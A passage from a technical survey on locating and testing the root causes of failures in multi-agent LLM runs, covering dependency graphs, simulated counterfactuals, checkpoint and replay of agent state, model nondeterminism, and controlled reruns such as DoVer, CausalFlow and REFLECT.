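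The diagnoses may not have been better than an ordinary judge's, though. The control was a random change, and the experiment didn't include repairs based on a transcript judge's answer. GPT-4o could also have improved a vague instruction without any causal analysis. The paper calls 15.4% the original success rate, but all 50 original runs had failed. The figure probably comes from rerunning them unchanged, in which case about one in seven succeeded by chance.

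### Labels on edges and rules for ranking

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph whose edges give more detail about how an error spreads. It first writes down how the task should go, based on the task, the agents' roles and instructions, the available tools and the wrong final answer. It ignores the intermediate steps at this stage because a run can remain consistent with itself after an early mistake, and a model that reads only the run may accept the mistake and everything that followed. If the expectations for the trip included checking whether prices were per night, step 74 would stand out even though the later steps are consistent with it.

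FALAT then collects suspicious steps and has a model label the link from each one to each later one:

| Label | Meaning | Consequence for the search |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | The later step builds on the earlier one | If the earlier step is wrong, blame moves back to it |
| Redundancy | The later step repeats the earlier one | Drop the repetition |
| No influence | The later step doesn't use the earlier one | Don't pass blame between them |
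| Error shift | The later step adds a new error or changes the old one | Keep the later step as a possible origin |
| Correction | The later step fixes the earlier one | Drop the earlier step if its effects end there |
| Dead end | Nothing later uses the result | Drop the step |

The label on a single link can determine which step is blamed. Suppose the model labels the link from step 73 to step 74 as a follow-up, because the lodging agent seems to have carried over its reading of the price. Blame then moves back to step 73, which LongRCA labels as the root cause. If the model labels the link "no influence" instead, blame stays on step 74. The log doesn't contain enough information to determine which label is right.

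FALAT keeps the three most likely candidates and checks whether fixing each one would lead to the right answer. It formally defines the root cause as the smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough to produce that answer. This definition covers a trip that fails for two independent reasons, where no single correction would work, but the experiments mostly treat the root cause as one step.

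*AgentTrace* builds a graph that connects consecutive actions by the same agent, messages with their recipients, and data with the actions that use them. It starts at the step where the error appeared, follows up to ten edges back, and scores every step it reaches. It doesn't use a language model and takes about 0.12 seconds per trace on average.

The method found the root cause in 94.9% of 550 artificial failures, but most of that accuracy seems to come from where steps are in the trace. Position features have 70% of the weight and were 87.3% accurate on their own. Features of the graph's structure, such as the number of edges at a node, were only 34.5% accurate on their own, and the best reported combination without position reached 45.6%. Position is unusually informative in this benchmark because the generator put 60% of the errors at step 2 or 3. The weights also came from artificial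 scenarios, a separate set of 50. The traces have only 8 to 15 steps, so going back ten edges from an error will often reach nearly every step before it.

The paper defends the position features by arguing that early decisions also shape everything after them in real systems. It reports 92.7% accuracy for errors at step 7 or later, which a simple preference for early steps couldn't achieve. However, the published formulas don't explain these results. Two of the four position features are the step's place in the trace and one minus that place, and averaging them gives every step the same value. The other two are depth in the graph and distance from the error, which also cancel out if the graph is a simple chain. The program probably weights the features in a way the formulas omit. Until someone tests the method on real traces, the 94.9% figure mainly measures how well it fits this generator.

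### How much the edges add

Building a graph also reorganizes the log and gives the model more chances to analyze it. Bakish and colleagues tried to separate these effects by showing the same model progressively richer versions of each log. For the most elaborate version, the *Adaptive Influence Graph*, a model inspects the log with tools and adds nodes and edges as it goes. Each edge records what the later node inherited and what went wrong as a result. A critic checks the graph for up to three rounds. Another model then follows the edges backward and shifts blame to an earlier node only if the original log supports it.

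These are the step accuracies for Opus-5 on 125 short Who&When logs, without the correct answer:

| What the model received | Step accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original log in one prompt | 46.4% |
| Log with consecutive steps by the same agent grouped | 48.8% |
| Grouped log with summaries and influence edges | 52.0% |
| Adaptive graph in one prompt | 50.4% |
| Adaptive graph explored with tools | 55.2% |

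Adding summaries and edges to the grouped log raised the score by 3.2 points, or four logs. The full method gained another four logs. No version used tools to explore the original log, so some of the last gain may come from the tools rather than the graph.

Weaker models benefited much more, but mostly from the grouping. Sonnet-4 went from 20.63% on the original log to 48.41% on the grouped one, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 19.84% to 45.24%. The grouped log contains exactly the same text as the original, with no summaries or causal edges. Sonnet-4 had often identified the right agent but the wrong step, so the clearer layout may have helped it keep track of step boundaries. When a graph method beats a judge reading the original log, much of its advantage may therefore come from formatting.

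*DeFA* provides the clearest evidence that the edges help. One of its ablations kept the candidate steps and their text but removed the edges along which errors spread and the explanations attached to those edges. Step accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%, so describing how an error spread evidently helps the model choose between candidates. The explanations may matter more than the connections, since the ablation removed both. Even with the edges, DeFA found only 17.2% of the labelled steps in logs of 33 steps or more, where tracing should be most useful.

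It is difficult to check whether the edges are correct. Bakish and colleagues note that nobody has annotated a reference graph for these logs, so they judge their graphs by the critic's checks and the accuracy of the final answer. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add an edge from one step to a later one only if the later step wouldn't have happened without the earlier one and the earlier one was enough to bring it about. They write both conditions with the *do* operator, but they have a language model judge from the log whether the conditions hold, and they say that they aren't claiming formal causal inference. The rule also excludes overdetermined causes, such as two wrong notes that would each have led to the same recommendation.

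Different models also produce different graphs from the same logs. For the Magentic-One logs, the average number of edges per graph ranged from 46 to 69 depending on the model. In one run, a browsing agent returned incomplete information about a programming language, the orchestrator passed it on at step 9, and an assistant invented the missing details at step 12. The first stage of DCFA attributed the failure to step 9 when it used Gemini 2.5 Pro's graph, and to step 12, the benchmark's label, when it used GPT-5's. So at least some of the edges must reflect the model's interpretation rather than a dependency recorded in the log.

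A program can identify some dependencies without interpretation, such as matching a tool result to its request when the log identifies both. DeFA does part of this by having a model infer the log's conventions once and an ordinary program apply them. These edges are more trustworthy than a model's opinion that one agent's reasoning influenced another's, but they can't show whether an agent used a tool result correctly.

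### Predicting what a correction would have done

A dependency shows that an error could have affected the outcome, but not that the run would have succeeded without it. Most of these methods therefore also use a model to predict the effect of correcting the error.

Calculating a counterfactual in a structural causal model takes three operations. *Abduction* infers the unobserved factors, such as random draws, from what happened. *Action* replaces the step being tested. *Prediction* recomputes the rest of the run with the same unobserved factors. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) turns them into instructions for a language model. Its method, A2P, has the model propose a hidden reason for the mistake, state a corrected action and simulate the next few steps, without building a graph. A model can't recover the random draws by reading the agent's output, so the abduction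 produces a plausible explanation rather than the values the formal calculation needs.

The benefit of prompting judges to reason about counterfactuals seems to depend heavily on the model or the exact setup. Weng and colleagues argue that judges perform badly because they don't reason this way. If that is the main problem, prompting them to do so should help considerably. A2P uses such a prompt, and in reruns for the DCFA paper with six models, it averaged 21.0% step accuracy on the short logs, against 20.8% for an all-at-once judge. On the Magentic-One logs, it averaged 8.3% against 3.7%. A2P's published figure on the short logs is 47.5%, using GPT-4o.

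DCFA makes its predictions more systematically. Given the right answer, a model writes a corrected version of the whole run. DCFA then combines the first i corrected steps with the remaining original steps, and a model predicts the outcome of the combination. With S(i) as the similarity between the predicted outcome and the right answer, the credit for step i is

ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

In the trip, if DCFA corrects the run up to step 74 but leaves step 83 as recorded, the lodging agent still recommends Lefferts Garden at $317. A model that treats the recorded steps as fixed will predict the same failure and give the note no credit. The prediction works only if the model ignores the old recommendation and predicts a new one. Text similarity is also a poor measure of success, since "five films" and "six films" are nearly identical but only one is right.

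The stage that uses these simulations raised step accuracy by an average of 1.9 points on the short logs and 3.5 points on the Magentic-One logs, the latter equivalent to two of the 58 logs. The stage also increased the running time from about 32 seconds to 300, partly because it used a local model.

Even a very good model would lack some of the information it needs. If the lodging agent had known that Lefferts Garden cost $634, it might have searched again for something cheaper. The log has no results for that search because the agent never ran it. Whether the trip could have stayed within $1,200 depends on which other places were available, and a model can only estimate that unless someone runs the search.

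## Restarting an agent from the middle of a recorded run

To find out whether the Fort Lauderdale trip would have succeeded with the right hotel price, someone has to restore the whole team of agents to its state just before the note at step 74, correct the note and let the agents continue. Everything else in the restored run has to match the original, because any other difference could also change the outcome.

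A log of messages is seldom enough to restart an agent from the middle of a run. For DoVer, Ma and colleagues needed failed runs they could restart to test suspected steps. The published Who&When logs didn't contain enough information, so they ran the tasks again and saved the state at every step.

### What has to be restored

Pakhomov and Nijkamp divide the state of a run at a given step into three parts:

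- The *agent-visible history* is everything in the model's input, such as the search result at step 72 of the trip.
- The *environment state* is whatever the tools read and change, including files, databases and web pages. The trip team's shared blackboard belongs here.
- The *process state* is what running programs have in memory, such as open files and the position of a random number stream.

The random number stream is easy to overlook. Programs usually generate random numbers with a formula that produces a fixed sequence from a starting value, the *seed*, and each draw moves the program one place along that sequence. To continue exactly as before, a restored program needs its position in the sequence as well as the seed.

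The restored files and running programs also have to come from the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only the files are restored, a running program still has later file contents in memory, and if only the program is restored, it works on files that later steps have changed. Some well-known coding agents have this problem because they undo file edits with Git but don't restore running processes.

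### Checkpoints

A *checkpoint* is a saved state that a developer can load later, but products differ in what they save. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves the agent's logical state, so loading a checkpoint won't restore a file that a command deleted. A container image includes the files but not the running programs, while some virtual-machine sandboxes save both.

Restoring a checkpoint completely matters more here than restoring it quickly. In tests by Dong and colleagues on coding tasks, the E2B sandbox took an average of 425 milliseconds to restore a checkpoint. DeltaBox took 1.9 milliseconds because it saves only what changed since the previous checkpoint. That large speedup helps software that backtracks constantly, but a developer who restarts one failed run 300 times would wait only about two minutes in total for E2B's restores.

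Even DeltaBox leaves out the operating system's kernel, files outside the task's repository and everything on remote servers. Checkpointing also has to be turned on before the failure, and adding it to two agent frameworks took Ma and colleagues considerable engineering work.

A restore can also fail without an error message. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, but the program kept using the databases already in memory. They noticed only because they compared *hashes*, short fingerprints computed from the data, before and after the restore.

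### Re-executing the recorded steps

If there is no checkpoint, a developer can start from a clean environment and rerun the recorded commands in order up to the step in question, without calling a model. This *prefix re-execution* rebuilds both the files and the process state, provided that the same commands always have the same effects. It is slower, taking about 14 seconds per restore in the DeltaBox tests, with roughly half of that time spent rerunning the commands.

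*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* checks every command it reruns on its coding tasks. It masks details such as timestamps and temporary paths, compares the output and the set of changed files with the original record, and drops the run at the first mismatch. Of 94 runs, 70 passed. Nearly all of the other 24 failed because a command printed something different, such as a random token or the same items in another order. The median first mismatch came at step 17.

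Dropping these runs skews the sample toward failures that ran out of steps. Among the failed runs the study selected, 90% of those that ran out of steps were replayable, compared with 66% of those that submitted an answer. The study added six replacements of similar length and ending, but they didn't correct the imbalance. Runs that ran out of steps made up 31% of the failed runs it selected and 38% of those it could replay. The replacements also had to be replayable, so failures involving unpredictable output are underrepresented.

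In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a weaker check. They restarted AppWorld runs at 590 points to compare an agent that had its full recent history with one that had a summary. For each pair, they confirmed that the hash of the task and the recorded commands was the same. This shows that both runs had the same task and commands, but their states could still differ if any command involves chance.

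AppWorld seems mostly repeatable. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no differences among 50 fresh starts on ten tasks, or among 25 restored copies on five others. However, when Liu and Lu replayed 71 failed AppWorld runs for *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), they found a case in which the same call returned matching responses but changed the database differently, so comparing only the tools' responses would not have revealed the difference. It disappeared when both copies used the same random numbers.

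### Replaying cached tool results

A third approach gives the agent recorded tool results without touching the environment. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each result under a hash of the tool's name and arguments, and returns it when the agent repeats the request. This takes little compute and works well for repeating an unedited run.

Replaying cached results works much less well for testing a correction, because the agent may then make a request that has no cached result, such as a new search for a cheaper apartment. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore calls for an explicit rule for unmatched requests. The developer could use the live tool, or have a model invent a result, which makes the test a simulated counterfactual. The developer could also abandon the run, but this would exclude the runs that the correction changed most, perhaps including the successes.

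Agreement with the original run can also be misleading when the replay restricts the agent. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that the tools called at each turn overlapped with those in the original runs by 0.87 to 0.90 for replays and 0.20 to 0.30 for live reruns. But the replays used recorded results and forced the choice of tool, so they were bound to score highly. Such replays can't show what an agent would have done after a correction, because the agent can't choose a different tool.

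### Tools that act on the outside world

Some steps send an email, charge a card or change a customer's record. Prefix re-execution repeats every such action that came before the restart point, and with any restart method the agent may take more of these actions after that point.

Dong and colleagues separate requests that are safe to repeat, such as downloading a software package, from those that change something remotely. For requests that change something, the remote service can offer cancellable transactions, the sandbox can hold back outputs, or someone can take a compensating action such as issuing a refund. However, a refund doesn't restore the original state exactly, and an email can't be taken back once a customer has read it.

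It is usually safer to keep the agent away from the real service. Shah uses mocked tools and treats real ones with side effects as out of scope, and *Executable Prefix Values* runs its agents without network access. A test copy of the service, if available, is more realistic than a mock. Web pages are harder to deal with, even when the agent only reads them, because they change. If the trip planner had searched a live booking site, a restart a month later could reuse the recorded price of Lefferts Garden, but any new search would return that day's prices.

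### Exact replay and replay in distribution

With *exact replay*, an unedited restored run repeats the original call for call. With *replay in distribution*, individual runs may differ, but each outcome is as likely as if the original run had continued from the restore point with new random draws.

Replay in distribution is enough to measure how much a correction raises the success rate. A developer compares corrected reruns from step 74 with *null reruns*, which start from the same point with nothing edited. Random variation must have the same distribution in both groups, but no single rerun has to match the original run.

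Exact replay is necessary to answer a question about one run, such as whether this trip would have succeeded with the right note and otherwise the same luck, but it may not be enough. Correcting the note changes the model's input, so the same random number may select a different word, and it becomes unclear what "the same luck" means. Shah describes sharing random numbers between diverging runs as hard and leaves it for later work.

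For deciding on a repair, the success rate is usually more useful anyway, because the next traveler's run won't have the same luck.

### Why hosted models vary even at temperature 0

*Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses each token, or piece of a word. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the token with the highest score, so the same input should give the same output, but models on a provider's servers often give different outputs anyway.

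The main reason is that servers process several users' requests in a batch. Batch size depends on how busy the server is and can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order affects the result. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

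The real differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can change which token the model chooses when two have almost the same score. The model then continues from a different word, and the two answers can diverge completely. In a September 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Thinking Machines Lab identified varying server load as the primary cause of the differences. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that setting a seed doesn't prevent them, because it controls only the random draws and not the arithmetic.

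The type and number of graphics processors also affect the output, although *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removes most of the variation. Providers may also replace a model without changing its name, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). Some current models don't accept a temperature setting.

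People who run a model themselves have more control. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes server software whose results don't depend on the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit, though solving it makes the model run slower.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp got identical output from all 34 repeated calls on their own server, but from none of four on a hosted model, although they sent the same requests with the same seed. The hosted test used temperature 1, and the provider may have ignored the seed, so it isn't evidence about temperature 0. It does suggest that developers should measure repeatability on the service they use. If a hosted model fails such a test, developers can use it only to answer questions about success rates.

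### Copies that matched each other but not the original

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tested whether a restored environment behaves like the original when no model is involved. They used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark with simulated tools, and wrote their own snapshot software for it. They replaced the agent with a fixed script that had the right answers. They chose 24 states from six kinds of task, at two difficulty levels, one third and two thirds of the way through.

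The tools failed at random in 5% or 20% of calls, and the script retried the failed calls. For each state, the experiment restored five copies from a snapshot, gave them the original run's seed and compared how they continued. The copies had identical hashes. The table shows how many of the 24 states had continuations that differed.

| Comparison | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
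| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Prefix re-execution against the live run | 0 | 0 |
| Restored snapshot against the live run | 9 | 20 |
| Five restored copies against each other | 0 | 0 |
| Snapshot with the random stream's position against the live run | 0 | 0 |

The snapshot didn't include the position in the random number stream. Suppose the live run had used 12 random numbers by the time of the snapshot. Its next tool call would use the 13th, but a restored copy with the same seed would start again from the first. All five copies started from the same wrong position, so they agreed perfectly with each other. Despite the shared seed, they matched the live run hardly more often than they would by chance, since continuations with unrelated tool failures would differ in about 45% and 84% of cases. Saving and restoring the position removed every divergence.

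The final grade was the same in every comparison because the script retried the call until it worked. A developer who compared only the final grades would have missed the fault in the snapshots. Nobody has measured how much this fault changes a real model's behavior. The effect could be larger than it was with the script, because an agent may change its plan after a failed call instead of retrying.

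The fault can also distort success rates. If every copy starts with the same seed, all of them get the same early tool failures, so five reruns would look like five independent samples but test only one set of early failures. Using a different stretch of random numbers does no harm in itself if the tool failures are equally likely.

### Measuring a replay certificate

A *replay certificate* is a measured rate at which a restored run agrees with the original when nobody edits anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined several methods that restart agents, including DoVer, CausalFlow and the work of Min and colleagues, and found that none reports the certificate needed to answer its question.

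*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, which isn't in their list, comes closer, but its figure of 70 out of 94 runs measures agreement only up to the restart point. It also compared eight restarts from the beginning with eight original runs on each of five tasks and found no significant difference. With samples that small, even 0 successes against 4 would not have been a significant difference. Restarting from the beginning also doesn't test whether a state from the middle of a run was restored correctly.

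The following procedure draws mainly on the rules that Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose for a larger experiment, which they haven't yet run.

1. Decide whether the question needs exact replay or replay in distribution. Before looking at any results, set the agreement rate or the largest acceptable difference.
2. Get a reference that doesn't depend on the snapshot. This can be the live run, continued without edits, or a separate run rebuilt by prefix re-execution. If the original run has already ended, its later actions can test the environment: apply them to a restored copy and compare the tool results with the recorded ones.
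3. Restore five copies and compare their hashes and final grades. A disagreement means that the restore isn't reliable, but agreement isn't enough to pass.
4. Carry out null reruns with the same model, settings and provider, and compare them with the reference. For exact replay, use the original random state and compare every call and result. For replay in distribution, give each rerun its own seed and compare success rates over enough reruns to detect the difference set in the first step.
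5. Change one saved value on purpose and confirm that the hash comparison detects it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's check caught all 45 such changes, yet it couldn't detect the missing stream position, because the snapshot had no field for it. Only the comparison with a separate reference can reveal that kind of omission.
6. Report how many restores agreed out of all those attempted, including any that crashed. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If the 24 states had been a random sample, 24 matches would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

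## Changing a suspected step and rerunning the agent

Once the trip-planning team is back in its state just before step 74, the choice of what to change determines which explanation of the failure the rerun tests.

### What each kind of edit tests

The first five edits in this table are the operations in Shah's Causal Agent Replay. Inserting a corrected instruction is a special case of editing the history, but it has its own row because several repair systems rely on it.

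| Edit | Example in the Fort Lauderdale trip | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the step | Have the lodging agent write the note at step 74 again | Did the outcome depend on chance at this step? |
| Force an action | Write "$317 per night" at step 74 | Would this particular action have changed the outcome? |
| Replace a tool result | Add "per night" to the search result at step 72 | Did the tool's output lead the agent astray? |
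| Edit the history | Remove the verifier's approval from the messages that later agents see | Did something the agents saw earlier affect what they did next? |
| Swap the model | Use a different model from step 73 onward | Would another model have coped from here? |
| Insert a corrected instruction | Tell the lodging agent to treat prices as nightly | Can guidance at this point rescue the run? |

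Redrawing a step can miss a mistake that the agent makes every time. The lodging agent misread all five prices the same way, so it would probably misread Lefferts Garden again. The redraw would then show no effect, even if the wrong note caused the failure.

Forcing a correct action avoids this problem, but a person or model has to supply that action and may know more than the agent did. *AgenTracer* (2025), for example, replaces actions with guidance from an "oracle" to find the decisive error. Suppose a developer pastes a finished, affordable itinerary into the planner's instructions near the end of the run. The run would probably succeed, but it would also succeed if the developer added the itinerary at almost any other step. When a correction contains the answer, a successful rerun doesn't show that the edited step caused the failure.

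*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) limits how much information a correction can give the agent. In its benchmark, a model reads a failed run by an agent doing back-office work for an online shop, then chooses one step to change and one replacement action. The software discards free-text fields such as reasons and summaries and shortens other text, so the model can't pass the agent a plan. A single action can still supply what the run was missing. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email, and nine of 13 models replaced it with their own. Canale and Soulis accept that a correction can work without being at the earliest cause.

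### How DoVer tests a suspicion

DoVer, the system by Ma and colleagues, automates the test for teams of agents led by an orchestrator. It has four stages:

1. *Trial segmentation.* A language model divides the log into trials, each of which begins when the orchestrator makes a new plan. The Who&When run with four attempts to reach a web page becomes four trials.
2. *Failure attribution.* A transcript judge names a suspected agent and step in each trial and gives a reason.
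3. *Intervention generation.* A model turns the suspicion into an edit. The edit either rewrites the orchestrator's instruction to another agent or revises its plan.
4. *Intervention execution.* DoVer restores the run at the suspected step, makes the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each edit.

DoVer tests each trial separately, so it doesn't have to choose one root cause for a run with several failed attempts. It can also tolerate wrong suspicions from the judge in the second stage, because the reruns are supposed to expose them.

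A failed rerun is hard to interpret if the agents ignored the edit. DoVer therefore has another model judge whether they followed it, and count how many of up to five milestones from a human-written solution each run reached. These judgments lead to one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|
| Validated | At least two of the three reruns succeed |
| Partially validated | Fewer than two succeed, but at least two follow the edit and make 20% more progress than the original run |
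| Refuted | Fewer than two succeed, and at least two follow the edit without making more than 20% more progress |
| Inconclusive | Anything else |

With five milestones, a gain of exactly one is 20%, which fits both of the middle rules as written.

Ma and colleagues applied DoVer to Magentic-One on three sets of tasks. They used a fourth set to test it on MathChat, a team of agents that solves math problems. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which also wrote the edits.

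| Tasks | Edited trials | Successful reruns | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus math problems | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

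GSMPlus has no human-written solution steps, so Ma and colleagues couldn't measure progress on it. The 49.0% figure for GSMPlus excludes about a third of the failures because DoVer produced an edit for only 141 of the 214 failed runs, partly because the model sometimes wrongly classified a run as containing no mistake.

Inconclusive verdicts are still useful to a developer because they can reveal that the agent lacks an ability that no rewritten instruction could supply. In one run, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article and look for a linked paper. The agent had no tool for jumping to the bottom, so it scrolled down one page and never reached the link. Ma and colleagues then gave it such a tool and improved its handling of PDF files. With those changes, DoVer's edits solved three tasks that had been inconclusive.

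A refuted verdict can result from a poor edit as well as a wrong suspicion. In a question about train times, the judge wrongly flagged the browsing agent for failing to find a data file it had already opened. DoVer told the agent to open the file, the agent did so, and the run failed again. The suspicion was wrong in this case, but the rules would give the same verdict if the judge had identified the right step and the edit was poor.

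### What happens when nobody edits the run

The main results for DoVer don't include null reruns, so the success rates combine the benefit of the edit with the benefit of a second attempt. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that have a model criticize the finished run and then revise the answer or continue for one more round. Neither method rescued any of 26 failed GAIA runs. But both started from the end of the run, so they don't show how often the agents would have recovered if rerun from the suspected step without the edit.

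Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) did run this control in *MASIF*, using some of the same systems. They studied "implicit failures", local mistakes that don't decide the outcome on their own. For each mistake, they restored the run and continued it twice, once with the original step and once with a correction by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the continued runs succeeded when the original run had failed.

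| System and tasks | Null reruns | Corrected reruns | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) |
| MathChat, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) |
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) |
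| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 (15.8 to 39.9) |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) |

On GSMPlus, the corrected reruns succeeded about as often as DoVer's, but 42.1% of the null reruns succeeded too. Much of DoVer's 49.0% success rate on these math problems may therefore have come from the second attempt. The two experiments used different models and edited different steps, so the difference between these percentages doesn't measure the effect of DoVer's edits. On Magentic-One, null reruns rarely succeeded, so a larger share of DoVer's successes there probably came from its edits.

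Corrections that reveal the answer could also explain the large gains on MMLU. Its questions are multiple-choice, so correcting one reasoning step can easily show which option is right. Huang and colleagues had Gemini write a local correction in the agent's role, but they didn't test whether the same correction would have worked at an unrelated step.

When Magentic-One runs that had originally succeeded were restarted without any edit, only 36.7% succeeded again. If a failed run on that system fails again after the suspected step is edited, that is therefore only weak evidence that the step didn't cause the original failure.

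Canale and Soulis build the control into their score, which they call *causal repair*:

causal repair = success rate after the replacement action − success rate after the original action

Both rates come from five reruns starting at the same step. Using the same step matters because the chance of recovery depends on where the agent restarts. Canale and Soulis selected failures from which the agent rarely recovered when restarted at its first irreversible action. On average, 3.5% of null reruns from that action succeeded, compared with 27.7% when they restarted the same runs at random steps.

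In the run with the incomplete email, null reruns succeeded three times out of five from step 42 and once out of five from step 43. When one model changed the amount of a refund at step 42, none of the five reruns succeeded, so the edit's causal repair was −60 points. Without the null reruns as a control, the edit would have looked ineffective rather than harmful.

The control in these two experiments keeps the suspected step as recorded. If the agent redrew that step instead, it could correct its own mistake. Suppose 5% of reruns succeed with the wrong note in place, 30% succeed when the agent rewrites the note, and 60% succeed with a forced correction. The correction raises the success rate by 55 percentage points over keeping the wrong note, but by only 30 over letting the agent rewrite it. The 55-point difference is relevant to what caused this failure, and the 30-point difference to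 whether an automatic correction helps more than a simple retry.

*Before the Fall* also compares how often an agent fails when restarted partway through a run with how often it fails from the start. If the two rates are equal, the agent may be unable to do the task, and no step in the run made failure more likely. Of 25 natural failures by small local models, 13 had a point from which failure was more likely, 5 were failures from the start, and 7 were unstable.

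### CausalFlow's responsibility score

*CausalFlow* tests single agents and doesn't begin with a suspect. It goes through every step before the last, has a language model propose three small corrections, and determines whether the run would succeed with each one. The *causal responsibility score* of step i is

CRS(i) = 1 if at least one correction makes the run succeed, and 0 otherwise

When several corrections work, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the fewest words. One success in three tries is enough for a score of 1, so chance alone can produce some of these scores.

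Several steps in a run can score 1. If the budget had been the trip's only problem, correcting the note at step 74, the recommendation at step 83 or the planner's allocation at step 86 might each have saved the trip. All three steps would then count as responsible, and the origin of the error could not be told from its symptoms by score alone.

According to the paper, most repaired runs have only one or two responsible steps, but the results of its own test on 100 failed runs from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, don't fit this. At 615 of the 825 steps tested, or about six per run, at least two of five proposed corrections succeeded. A model that can solve the problem can probably write the solution into almost any step.

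The repair prompt also contains the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the success rate of individual corrections from 62.6% to 41.4% on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult web-search questions, and from 64.7% to 58.7% on medical browsing tasks. It made almost no difference on GSM8K, and on MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks, corrections succeeded slightly more often without the answer. So having the answer in the prompt explains some of the success on the search and browsing tasks, but not why so many steps were identified as responsible on GSM8K.

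CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The table compares it with two simpler methods. In *Self-Refine*, a model criticizes and rewrites its own solution, and in *Self-Reflection*, it explains why its answer was wrong and tries again.

| Benchmark | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection | How CausalFlow determined the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 52.4% | 2.9% | 21.3% | Prediction |
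| MBPP | 41.2% | 80.3% | 56.4% | Execution |
| SealQA Hard | 21.9% | 16.7% | 17.3% | Prediction |
| MedBrowseComp (medical browsing) | 44.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% | Prediction |

Only the MBPP result comes from running the corrected code and its tests. On the other three benchmarks, a language model predicted or graded the outcome. One passage in the appendix describes GSM8K as executed, but the main protocol and the detailed setup describe prediction. Simulated counterfactuals therefore account for 354 of the 555 repairs.

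In a manual check of 30 repairs on each of the two search benchmarks, the manual grades matched the model's in 90.9% and 86.2% of the cases clear enough to score. This supports the model's grading, but a person reading a repair can't see what a changed search would have returned, so the check doesn't replace a rerun.

On MBPP, where the evidence is strongest, Self-Refine repaired almost twice as large a share of failures as CausalFlow. The paper's counts for CausalFlow on MBPP are inconsistent, with 523 passes and 488 failures out of 947 tasks, but no interpretation of them would eliminate Self-Refine's lead. CausalFlow made smaller edits, and its repaired steps scored 0.82 on a measure of similarity to the originals, compared with 0.68 for Self-Refine. Smaller edits help show where a program went wrong, but a developer who only wants working code would do better with Self-Refine.

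On GSM8K, CausalFlow's repairs raised accuracy from 75.0% to 88.1%, the same as a model that answered directly. The initial accuracy was lower because CausalFlow requires the agent to record its work as typed steps, so many of the failures it had to repair may have come from its own recording format.

CausalFlow also reports the *precision* of its responsibility score, which is the share of flagged steps for which some correction makes the run succeed. This should be 100% by definition, because CausalFlow flags a step only when a correction has worked, but the reported values range from 68% to 84%. Precision may have been measured with a second set of corrections that failed for some of the flagged steps, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

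### Placebos and repairs at the wrong step

Null reruns can't separate the effect of a correction's content from the effect of interrupting the agent with a message, so *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs stronger controls. REFLECT diagnoses a likely error, writes a patch for it, and replays the run with the patch. If the outcome changes, REFLECT compares the failed and successful versions to refine its choice of step. DoVer, by contrast, uses the rerun mainly to accept or reject a suspicion.

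Lin and colleagues report that REFLECT found the error more accurately than other methods using the same model on all four benchmarks they tried. The gains were largest on traces with structured tool calls. REFLECT can also work without being given the correct answer to the task.

As Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe the procedure, the patch is a repair message that REFLECT inserts into the recorded conversation. The experiments include placebo and wrong-step controls, which rule out different explanations from a null rerun:

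| Control | What the agent gets | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Null rerun | The original run, with no edit | The agent would have recovered anyway |
| Placebo | A similar message without the diagnosis | Any message at this point would have helped |
| Wrong step | A repair at a different step | The repair works wherever it appears, perhaps because it contains the answer |

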